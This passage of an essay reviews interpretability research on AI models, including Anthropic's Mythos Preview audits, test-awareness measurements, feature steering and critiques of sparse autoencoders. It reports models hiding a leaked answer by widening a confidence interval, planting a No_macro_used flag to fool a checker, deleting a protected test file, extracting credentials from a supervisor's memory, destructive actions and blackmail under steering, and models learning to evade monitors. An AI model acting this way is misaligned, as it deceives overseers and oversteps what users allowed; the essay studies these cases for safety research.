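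Gurnee and colleagues also applied their theory by training a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing them largely undid the improvement. But the technique poses a risk for auditors, because it trains the model to fill the part of its internal states that the lens can read with reassuring words.

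### Did Mythos Preview know when it was being tested?

In the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported how it used such tools. Anthropic's audits put the model in invented situations and record what it does. If the model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Anthropic first removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It then applied a verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply, and checked whether the explanation mentioned an evaluation. The explanations showed no sign of test awareness in 83.0% of turns, were ambiguous in 9.4%, and showed awareness in 7.6%. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model did not put it into words. Of the conversations, 71.3%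 showed no unspoken awareness, and the other 28.7% may have shown some. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's everyday coding work and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

Alexander gives the result as 8% to 17%, where the upper figure counts every ambiguous turn as aware. Alexander attributes these numbers to a linear probe, but they came from the verbalizer. Anthropic also built a probe, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

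The weak correlation matters because the verbalizer may report suspicions that the model did not have. In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a criminal marketplace and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Most people reading that conversation would suspect a test, and the verbalizer, a language model given only the activations, might infer one too. For the published autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that more realistic prompts reduced the measured awareness. But realistic prompts would also make the verbalizer less likely to infer a test, so this check cannot distinguish the model's awareness from the verbalizer's inference.

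Steering gives better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model's misbehaviour in audits increased moderately, mainly because it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Random directions had smaller effects or no significant effect, so the test-awareness directions do influence the model itself. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

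An experiment with the Jacobian lens supports the same conclusion. In a test that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reason to blackmail an engineer, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". These words come from the model's own directions, not from a second network's description. Sonnet never blackmailed anyone in the ordinary test, but it did in 7% of cases when the researchers suppressed concepts related to fakeness. This shows that the 0% rate was partly due to the test, but 7% is not a reliable estimate of what Sonnet would do in a real situation, because the suppression may have left some of the suspicion in place or disturbed the model's judgment in other ways.

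### An answer the model was not supposed to see

The card also describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that had to estimate a number without looking at certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer, 0.917, appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked value without mentioning the leak and widened its confidence interval so that the answer would look less suspicious.

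No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The verbalizer's explanation included the line "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

Alexander correctly stresses that this line came from the activations and not from the model's written reasoning. But the written reasoning had already revealed much of the scheme. The model wrote that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A careful reader of the transcript could have caught the scheme, so here the tools mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the cover-up.

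The tools revealed more in a less famous case, in which a model that had to complete a task without macros used them anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to true at the top of its script. The model's output didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a marker meant to signal compliance to "potential checkers". Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning about a grader affected the model's behaviour, but the variable served no purpose in the program, and deceiving a checker is a plausible reason for including it.

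In another case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder had no active feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain the feature. That may be right, but an auditor who relied only on the autoencoder would have found no sign that the model was representing its grader internally.

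### Turning risk features up and down

A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials it needed and said so. When the user replied "But you did it before!", the model searched the computer for secret tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so.

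According to Alexander, blocking these features made the model more aggressive, but the card reports that the model searched for credentials less when Anthropic suppressed the feature for unsafe and risky code. It searched less because it did not consider looking in the memory and tried ordinary methods instead. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model also searched less, because it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

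According to Anthropic, the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Amplifying the feature slightly makes the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to take it, but amplifying it strongly triggers something like guilt, and the model refuses. Someone who knew only the label "unsafe and risky code" could not have predicted this and would not know whether to turn the feature up or down.

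Steering the model towards particular emotions produced the clearest unintended effect. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. It stopped each session just before that action and let the model continue under different kinds of steering. Pushing the activations towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while "frustration" and "paranoia" reduced them. Anthropic called this somewhat unexpected. The calmer model spent less time deliberating, which was usually how it noticed the risk. In sessions without steering, positive emotions also tended to be higher just before a destructive action, so the result is probably not just a side effect of the intervention.

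Interpretability researchers can fairly call these experiments a success. They found internal states that accompany bad behaviour, showed that changing those states changes the behaviour, and found a believable explanation that nobody would have reached by reading transcripts. To a pessimist, it matters more that the researchers had to try each intervention to learn what it would do. A company that tried to make its model safer by making it calmer would have made it more destructive. Trial and error is acceptable when a mistake destroys some files, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a mistake that kills everyone.

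Anthropic also tried to find out how training had produced these behaviours, but had little success with explanations based on the model's internals. A feature's effect often changed during training, so its effect in one version was a poor guide to its effect in the next. In some cases, the researchers made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases, which fits what Marks had concluded from the auditing game.

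The problem persisted after Anthropic found it. Anthropic believed that the final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions much less often and less severely than the versions it had studied. But in its June 2026 report on the next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

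### Where feature dictionaries stand

The Mythos assessment shows that sparse autoencoders are still in everyday use. During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which certain features were unusually active. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active as the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed, but it never trained the model directly against the features. Doing so could have taught the model to evade them.

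*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of these dictionaries. It found that people often conflate recovering the true features, labelling them correctly, identifying computations that the model really uses, and being useful for a task, even though success at one does not imply success at another.

Makelov and colleagues give an example of how steering can mislead. Researchers edit a model along a direction with two components. One tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other can change the output but is normally dormant. The edit carries the signal from the first to the second, so the answer changes as expected, but through a route the model never uses on its own. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally works than it seems.

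The survey's practical comparisons are mixed. On a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple steering method scored 84.5 and a dictionary-based one scored 42.3, but they worked on different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only cause of the gap. On artificial data, a Top-K autoencoder limited to 20 features at a time recovered 98.4% of the true features, while one limited to 50 recovered 23.4%. With a real model, researchers must choose this limit without knowing the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite evidence that dictionaries get about the same results on some automated scores whether the model is trained or has random weights. The 2023 check with shuffled weights did reveal a difference, but later researchers cannot assume that every score would.

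Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They list known failures of dictionaries, including dead features, duplicates and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. They also warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. This resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares say about complexity outrunning understanding. But Barez and colleagues conclude that the field is worth pursuing, partly because behavioural tests alone are not robust against a model that deceives its developers.

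### "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability"

The most mathematical criticism of 2026 is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate the model, and researchers usually check the approximation on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff ask how bad it can get on text chosen to make it fail. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

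They first rephrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either. If 11 features stay in the top 20, the two lists contain 29 different features between them, and the score is 11/29, or 0.38. Converted back from their average scores, the results for sparse autoencoders are roughly as follows:

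| Model | Features kept after replacing one word | Features kept after rephrasing the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In their main illustration, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features for pathogens. After a small wording change, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who trusted them would let the request through. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise come from the worst layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The newer models in the table did better, but none kept all its features.

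The formal part of the paper defines what it would mean for a stand-in to be faithful. For a sparse autoencoder, take a set H of activations that a sentence and its paraphrases can produce. The autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on that set if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

which means that no single number in its copy is ever off by more than δ. The autoencoder counts as faithful if δ is small enough. For a transcoder, the definition compares its output with the output of the component it replaces.

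Researchers usually can't calculate the smallest δ exactly, but they can find a lower and an upper bound for it. An attack searches for the largest error it can find, and a verification program proves that no error exceeds some higher value. If the attack finds an error of 0.6 and the program rules out anything above 0.9, the true worst case is somewhere between the two. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, so much that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there still allow meaningful interpretations. The attack also found larger errors in those layers, so the increase is not just a result of weakness in the verification program.

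How far this result applies to real models depends on several assumptions. One is that features should persist when a sentence is paraphrased, which is reasonable only if the model treats both versions alike. GPT-2 often does not. Replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time, and a good dictionary should reflect such changes. The set H also includes points between the activations of real sentences. Some of these might never be produced by any text, so the worst case may be worse than anything an auditor would encounter. The guarantee is also too weak in one respect, because it covers only one layer at a time. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets were about five times too small to join the layers into a proof about the whole model.

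Ladner and Althoff also showed that training can reduce the problem. When they retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder with the verification program's error bound added to its training objective, the bound fell by about 90%, and fewer features were active at a time. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every change in the set, which they attribute mostly to GPT-2's own fragility. They add that a perfectly faithful dictionary could still lack the feature for something dangerous. They present their work as a first step towards formally verified interpretations, and nobody has yet done the same for a model the size of Claude.

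They did not test the newer tools, so their criticism does not apply directly to those tools. But the Jacobian lens is also a stand-in, because it replaces all the model's later layers with one averaged table. A natural language autoencoder passes everything through text, which can introduce more errors.

### How far people trusted the new tools

Anthropic claimed that natural language autoencoders had "meaningfully advanced our ability to audit AIs for hidden motivations", but it also called the auditing game a toy model and interpreted the results cautiously. Both statements are fair, because finding a planted objective in about one attempt in seven is a real improvement on less than one in thirty but still far from Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

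In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that nobody could read an AI's thoughts yet. The literal claim is harder to defend after 2026, because researchers have recovered secret words, suspicions and intermediate steps that did not appear in the models' outputs. But Yudkowsky and Soares worried mainly about how developers would respond to the thoughts they found.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, shares some of that worry. He compares punishing a model for its readable thoughts to repressing every taboo thought one notices, which only pushes such thoughts out of reach. He writes that alignment researchers find themselves "lobotomists" when they had hoped to be like programmers making elegant corrections.

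In September, critics accused OpenAI of design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to make the model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its plans. Some people suggested relying on interpretability instead. According to Alexander, experts in alignment and interpretability replied that it was not good enough yet.

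## What would change each side's mind

A hopeful reader and a pessimist can accept every number in the same paper and disagree more than they did before, without either reasoning badly. How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought it was if their view was right, and how likely if their view was wrong.

### How one result can push two readers apart

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4.

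odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Two invented readers, Ruth and Omar, consider whether Anthropic's 2024 report of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet supports the claim that people will learn to check a dangerous AI reliably before anyone builds one. Ruth thinks large networks are full of concepts people can name, so a rich company would find millions of them whether or not people learn to check a dangerous AI in time. Omar had doubted that the method would work on a large model at all unless people can eventually understand networks.

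| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the claim, before | 5% | 40% |
| Odds before | 1 to 19 | 2 to 3 |
| Chance of the result if the claim is true | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is false | 90% | 20% |
| Odds multiply by | 1.06 | 4 |
| Odds after | 1 to 18 | 8 to 3 |
| Chance of the claim, after | 5.3% | 73% |

Both become more hopeful, but the gap between them grows from 35 percentage points to 67.

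Readers of the same paper can also move in opposite directions, because it contains more than one result. Anthropic's paper did not compare dictionaries with rival methods on a practical task. If Omar gives that omission a 50% chance when the claim is true and a 90% chance when it is false, the omission alone would lower his confidence in the claim from 40% to 27%. If he counts both results and treats them as independent, he ends at 60%.

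To change her mind, Ruth needs a result that she would hardly ever expect unless the claim were true. Suppose she gives a demanding audit a 50% chance of success if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. A success would multiply her odds by 50, raising her probability from 5% to 72%. A failure would also have to count against the claim, lowering her probability to 2.6%. If Omar agreed about the audit, a failure would lower his from the original 40% to 25%.

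In the LessWrong post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a user asked how much to change their mind given evidence that sparse autoencoders produce similar results on networks with random weights. The title compares this to a well-known brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon. One person replied that Anthropic had already tried the method on random weights in 2023. That person had also described a feature for a word's position, which a random network would not produce. Readers who already knew this had less reason to change their minds than readers new to the problem.

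Soares writes at the start of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that he tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress surprised him about equally often in each direction, and ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress. Doing the same for interpretability would help both sides avoid predictable surprises. Pessimists should expect more from the next paper if results keep impressing them, and enthusiasts should expect less if their tools keep performing worse than simpler ones.

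### The pessimists' demands as tests

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he did not care how anyone made a powerful AI safe, as long as there was "justifiable cause to believe" that it would not kill literally everyone. No laboratory can measure that directly, but the pessimists' specific complaints suggest five things researchers could check.

One result that would convince pessimists is a figure, confirmed by outsiders, for the share of a large model's computation that a tool explains, with some limit on what the rest could do. Payor wanted researchers to notice lethal plans subtler than any he could list, and nobody can promise that without knowing how much of a model their tool leaves out. OpenAI came closest in 2024, when it expressed the loss from its GPT-4 dictionary in terms of computing power, but that figure does not show how many concepts the dictionary missed or whether any of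 them were dangerous.

Pessimists also want a tool to find a plan that nobody planted or was looking for. Casper came close to proposing this test in May 2024. In predictions reproduced on Manifold, he gave a 5% chance that Anthropic would find and fix a fault that had no examples in the dictionary's training data. He said he would be "really impressed", because it would show an understanding of the network that generalises. His example was a model with a hidden tendency to turn on its users, caught using a dictionary trained without any examples of that behaviour.

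The closest results came two years later, from other tools. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to trace why Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its tools also revealed a small deception that nobody had planted, the variable named No_macro_used. But people could see the Russian replies without any tool, and a misleading variable name is far less serious than a plan to disempower anyone. When auditors had to find a serious hidden objective, it was one Anthropic had planted.

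Researchers can't fairly be blamed for not finding a plan that no model has, and they can only practise on substitutes. In point 13, Yudkowsky explains why he expects substitutes to fall short. His example of a problem that appears late is an AI deceiving its developers. He guesses that this appears about as late as the average problem, which would mean that around half of all the problems first appear after it. To prepare for those, researchers would have to foresee every one, produce it early in a weaker system, and find a solution that still works on the real problem, which he calls "possibly kinda hard".

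Another demand is that a tool should stay reliable when developers use it to monitor a model during training. In experiments, models can learn to evade a monitor when training rewards them for satisfying it. Anthropic has come closest to a safeguard, because it used features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview but never trained the model against them. That may not avoid the problem completely, and it doesn't show how reliable a tool would be under pressure from training. Mowshowitz, in a discussion of *AI #32*, thought that people who worked for long enough on one unchanging model might get a good lie detector, but that each use of it would add some of this pressure. Developers could measure the effect by withholding one tool from everyone who adjusts the training and publishing how often it detects something the other tools missed.

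The tools would also have to keep working on more capable models. Researchers could test this by choosing a tool and a way to interpret its results on one generation of models, keeping both unchanged for the next, and checking the results against a written prediction. The closest existing example is a study of rhyming couplets. Anthropic saw Claude 3.5 Haiku plan its rhyme in 2025, and found signs of the same planning in the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. But the team used a new tool the second time, and nobody had committed to a prediction beforehand. The evidence from Mythos Preview is less encouraging, since a feature's effect in one version poorly predicted its effect in the next, even within a single training run.

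Suppose such a test succeeded for five generations running. If each success had a 90% chance when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the five would multiply Ruth's odds by about 7.6 and raise her probability from 5% to 29%. Yudkowsky would reject those percentages. He argues in points 12 to 15 that greater intelligence opens up new options, that some problems appear only in fully dangerous systems, and that a sudden gain in ability may break many safeguards at once. If he is right, the tools would pass all five tests whether or not they would fail the sixth, and the successes should hardly change anyone's mind. Much of the disagreement is about whether to expect such a sharp break. No experiment on harmless models can settle that, although a long run of gradual changes would make a sharp break less plausible.

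The last test is whether a company would stop because of what it saw inside a model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would know what to do after catching an AI with dangerous thoughts. It would be reassuring if a company announced beforehand which internal reading would make it stop, got that reading, and stopped even though doing so hurt the company. Examples are hard to find. Anthropic has corrected training problems that interpretability features revealed. It also held back Mythos Preview from the public, but because of what the model could do to the world's software, not because of anything it saw in the activations. Stopping after a model has misbehaved is an easier test, because the company can act on the behaviour without relying on an internal reading.

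In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he could imagine Anthropic declining to make a dangerous system more powerful. But he was gloomy about what would happen a year or two later, when the same technology reached companies and governments that did not share their worry. A responsible halt by one company would therefore improve his opinion of that company but make him only slightly more hopeful about the outcome.

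### What would count against the researchers

Interpretability researchers have said less about what would prove them wrong. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire grants that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain, but it does not name a result that would make it give up. A reader of Casper's *EIS XIII* was more specific, saying he would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year in testing its method's robustness.

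The clearest bad sign would be if simple alternatives kept outperforming the tools. This has already happened with dictionaries, most plainly when linear probes were better at recognising harmful requests. Google DeepMind's team treated that result as evidence and moved its effort elsewhere. A fairer test would give both groups of auditors the same time, computing power and data, and a problem with no labelled examples, since probes depend on them.

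If the simple methods kept performing better there too, interpretability researchers could still contribute to safety, but they would have to claim less understanding. Astral Codex Ten describes a probe as a primitive lie detector at best, and says that people learn very little from it about how an AI works.

Auditors can also fail by missing hidden objectives. Anthropic's 2026 auditors missed them in most attempts but did better than auditors with other tools, so the result doesn't show that the new tools add nothing. It would be a bad sign if their success rate stayed flat as the tools improved, or fell as models became better at concealment. Researchers should also publish how often their auditors report hidden objectives in models that have none. If a tool reports a hidden objective in 15 of 100 models that have one and in 15 of 100 that don't, its report is no evidence of a hidden objective.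 If it reports one in only 1 of the 100 models without one, a report multiplies the odds of a real objective by 15.

The tools might also improve every year and still fall further behind the models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, and there are some signs of it. OpenAI found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the one for a smaller model. But when Ladner and Althoff rephrased sentences, features were more stable in several recent models than in GPT-2. Settling the question would require applying one measure to several generations of the same company's models, and allowing for how much was spent on each tool. Nobody seems to have published such a series.

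### People who changed their minds

Practical results have made some people more optimistic about interpretability and others less. The DeepMind team lowered its expectations of dictionaries after they lost to other methods, and Nanda gave up most of his hope of reverse-engineering a whole model. Charbel-Raphaël, who had attacked almost every argument for the field, came to think progress was more feasible, mainly because of the same dictionaries. Nanda had started out much more hopeful than Charbel-Raphaël, so these opposite shifts could bring their views closer together.

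One trader on Yudkowsky's prediction market also became more optimistic about how fast interpretability could progress after working on it for some time. He concluded that the field was about as hard as an ordinary science and had moved slowly mostly because hardly anyone besides Olah's team had tried. Simple ideas such as autoencoders "tend to just work", he wrote. But he was still mostly as worried as before, and did not expect this progress to be enough to understand dangerous systems in time, which he considered much harder.

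Yudkowsky's largest visible change of mind was about politics. In 2021, discussing a worldwide shutdown of progress in computing, he said that humanity "was never going to go down that route". When someone proposed making the public afraid of AGI research, he asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone died at the end, though he added that he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy. Less than two years later he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt. MIRI reorganised itself around that aim because its leaders had come to doubt that technical work would produce results soon enough. Slow technical progress can evidently change pessimists' plans, but it is unknown whether fast progress would reverse that change.

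### Have the pessimists moved the goalposts?

The charge would be serious if true, since no evidence could meet a standard that rises with every success. But from 2021 to 2025, Yudkowsky kept asking the same question as the tools in his examples improved. In 2021 he expected researchers to have an interesting pattern from layer 47 when they needed to know whether an AI was plotting to kill them. In 2022 he wrote that graphs of attention do not help with the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" In 2025 he and Soares applauded Transluce for explaining a mistake about decimals, but still denied that anyone could read an AI's thoughts.

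The pessimists' emphasis in 2025 on what developers would do after an alarm was not new, although it could look like a demand added just as the tools were starting to work. Points 26 and 27 of *AGI Ruin* had already argued that finding a plan inside an AI does not make a safe AI possible, and that training against a detector hides thoughts as well as removing them. By their own account, their support for funding interpretability did not appear suddenly either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars for AI safety as a whole would produce "mostly noise", but he had praised Olah as an exception before that.

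The comparison with Deep Blue is harder to defend because it sets a far higher standard than anyone needs to meet to answer the question about killing. Readers who take it as the goal, rather than a description of how little people know, will think the standard has risen.

They have kept their question fixed, but they have never said how often a tool must catch a planted plan, or in how capable a model, before they would raise their estimate from a fiftieth to a tenth. Without such a threshold, no one can prove either that they have changed their standard or that they would have accepted a result that met it.

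### Do laboratories call everything a breakthrough?

Casper thought that Anthropic and its staff sent the same three messages with every new interpretability paper: the progress was groundbreaking, the model was even more interpretable than they had thought, and much remained to be done. He also objected that Anthropic does not submit this research to peer review, and that the 2024 paper left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron seems to have a simple meaning but does not.

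The announcements support his view fairly well. According to the 2023 announcement, the main remaining obstacle was engineering, no longer science. In 2024 the public got its first detailed look inside a commercial model, and in 2025 Amodei felt close to solving the problem. In the year after each announcement, the difficulties proved larger than it had suggested.

But the same company has also published its doubts. Anthropic asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat these short reports like a colleague's early thoughts at a lab meeting. In the July edition, two months after the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah listed the field's next five hurdles. Anthropic's technical papers also describe their failures at length. OpenAI was blunt about its dictionary's faults, and DeepMind publicised a result that made its research programme look worse. The charge applies much more to Anthropic's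 front page than to laboratories in general.

Two replies to Casper defended a certain amount of hype. One said that eye-catching results build enthusiasm for a field that needs it. The other said that a company that boasts attracts critics, who then find the flaws sooner. Casper's own post is some evidence for that, but the criticism helps little if legislators see only the boast.

### Bets and forecasts

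The most carefully worded forecast from a pessimist is Yudkowsky's question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, he asks whether anyone will have found something inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, a rough date for the world before deep learning. AI in 2006 could store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, he argues, but could not invent a good joke or hold a realistic conversation. If researchers find only the sort of thing that older programs also contained, they have not explained how language models do what those programs couldn't.

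The terms exclude known statistical methods and algorithms that neuroscientists had described by 2006. Yudkowsky writes that the discovery that a model stores places as coordinates would be a "mighty" triumph but would not count, because video games already stored them that way. When a trader asked for an example of behaviour whose explanation would count, he offered "being able to talk like a person". He also agreed that a new or more compact way of representing interventions, meaning deliberate changes that reveal cause and effect, would definitely qualify.

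Most of the famous results probably fail these terms. Planning a line towards its last word and looking up a sum in a table are both old ideas in AI, though a judge might hesitate over Claude's way of combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Global workspace theory was already established in 2006, so a close fit with Claude in Anthropic's 2026 comparison would weaken the case for a yes.

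The price on Yudkowsky's question fell from 34% to 26% and then to 20%. The 20% price came after Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, so traders evidently did not think this work had made a yes much more likely. These prices are weak evidence, however, because a single purchase of 3,000 units of play money once moved the price from 32% to 35%. Yudkowsky judges the outcome himself and sold his own shares to avoid an apparent conflict of interest.

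The trader who had become more optimistic thought the criterion might not make sense. He argued that if people came to understand everything a language model does and the answer was still no, something would be wrong with the question, because any new ability must consist of smaller parts that people can understand. Another trader imagined a model built from a dozen familiar components, where only the arrangement was new. The question is also a poor guide to safety. A new theory of humour would resolve it to yes without protecting anyone, but a perfect detector of plots against humanity would not, because people in 2006 already knew what a plot was.

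Casper's ten predictions were better suited to the purpose, because each had a probability and he published his score. Optimists have mostly given dates without probabilities. Amodei set 2027 as Anthropic's target. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that he expected people to have fully decoded neural networks by 2028, but Goodfire calls the timeline uncertain in its own essay.

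| Forecast or target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casper: ten things Anthropic's paper might do | May 2024 | The three likely ones happened, the seven unlikely ones did not |
| Manifold: at least eight of Casper's ten achieved on a large model | May 2025 | No |
| Yudkowsky: a pattern unfamiliar in 2006 | End of 2026 | Not yet due, latest price 20% |
| Amodei: reliable detection of most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due |
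| Ho: neural networks fully decoded | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: a reliable scan for very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

Other recorded forecasts have too few participants to be of much use. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* had eight traders and stood at 33%. Its resolution depends on whether researchers generally accept that they understand most of the model's computation, which is very open to dispute.

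Hardly anyone has said in advance which result would change their mind about whether interpretability can help people survive superhuman AI. Yudkowsky came closest in 2021, when he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone and hoped for a miracle that would violate some part of his picture of the world. He did not say which part, or how anyone would recognise the miracle.
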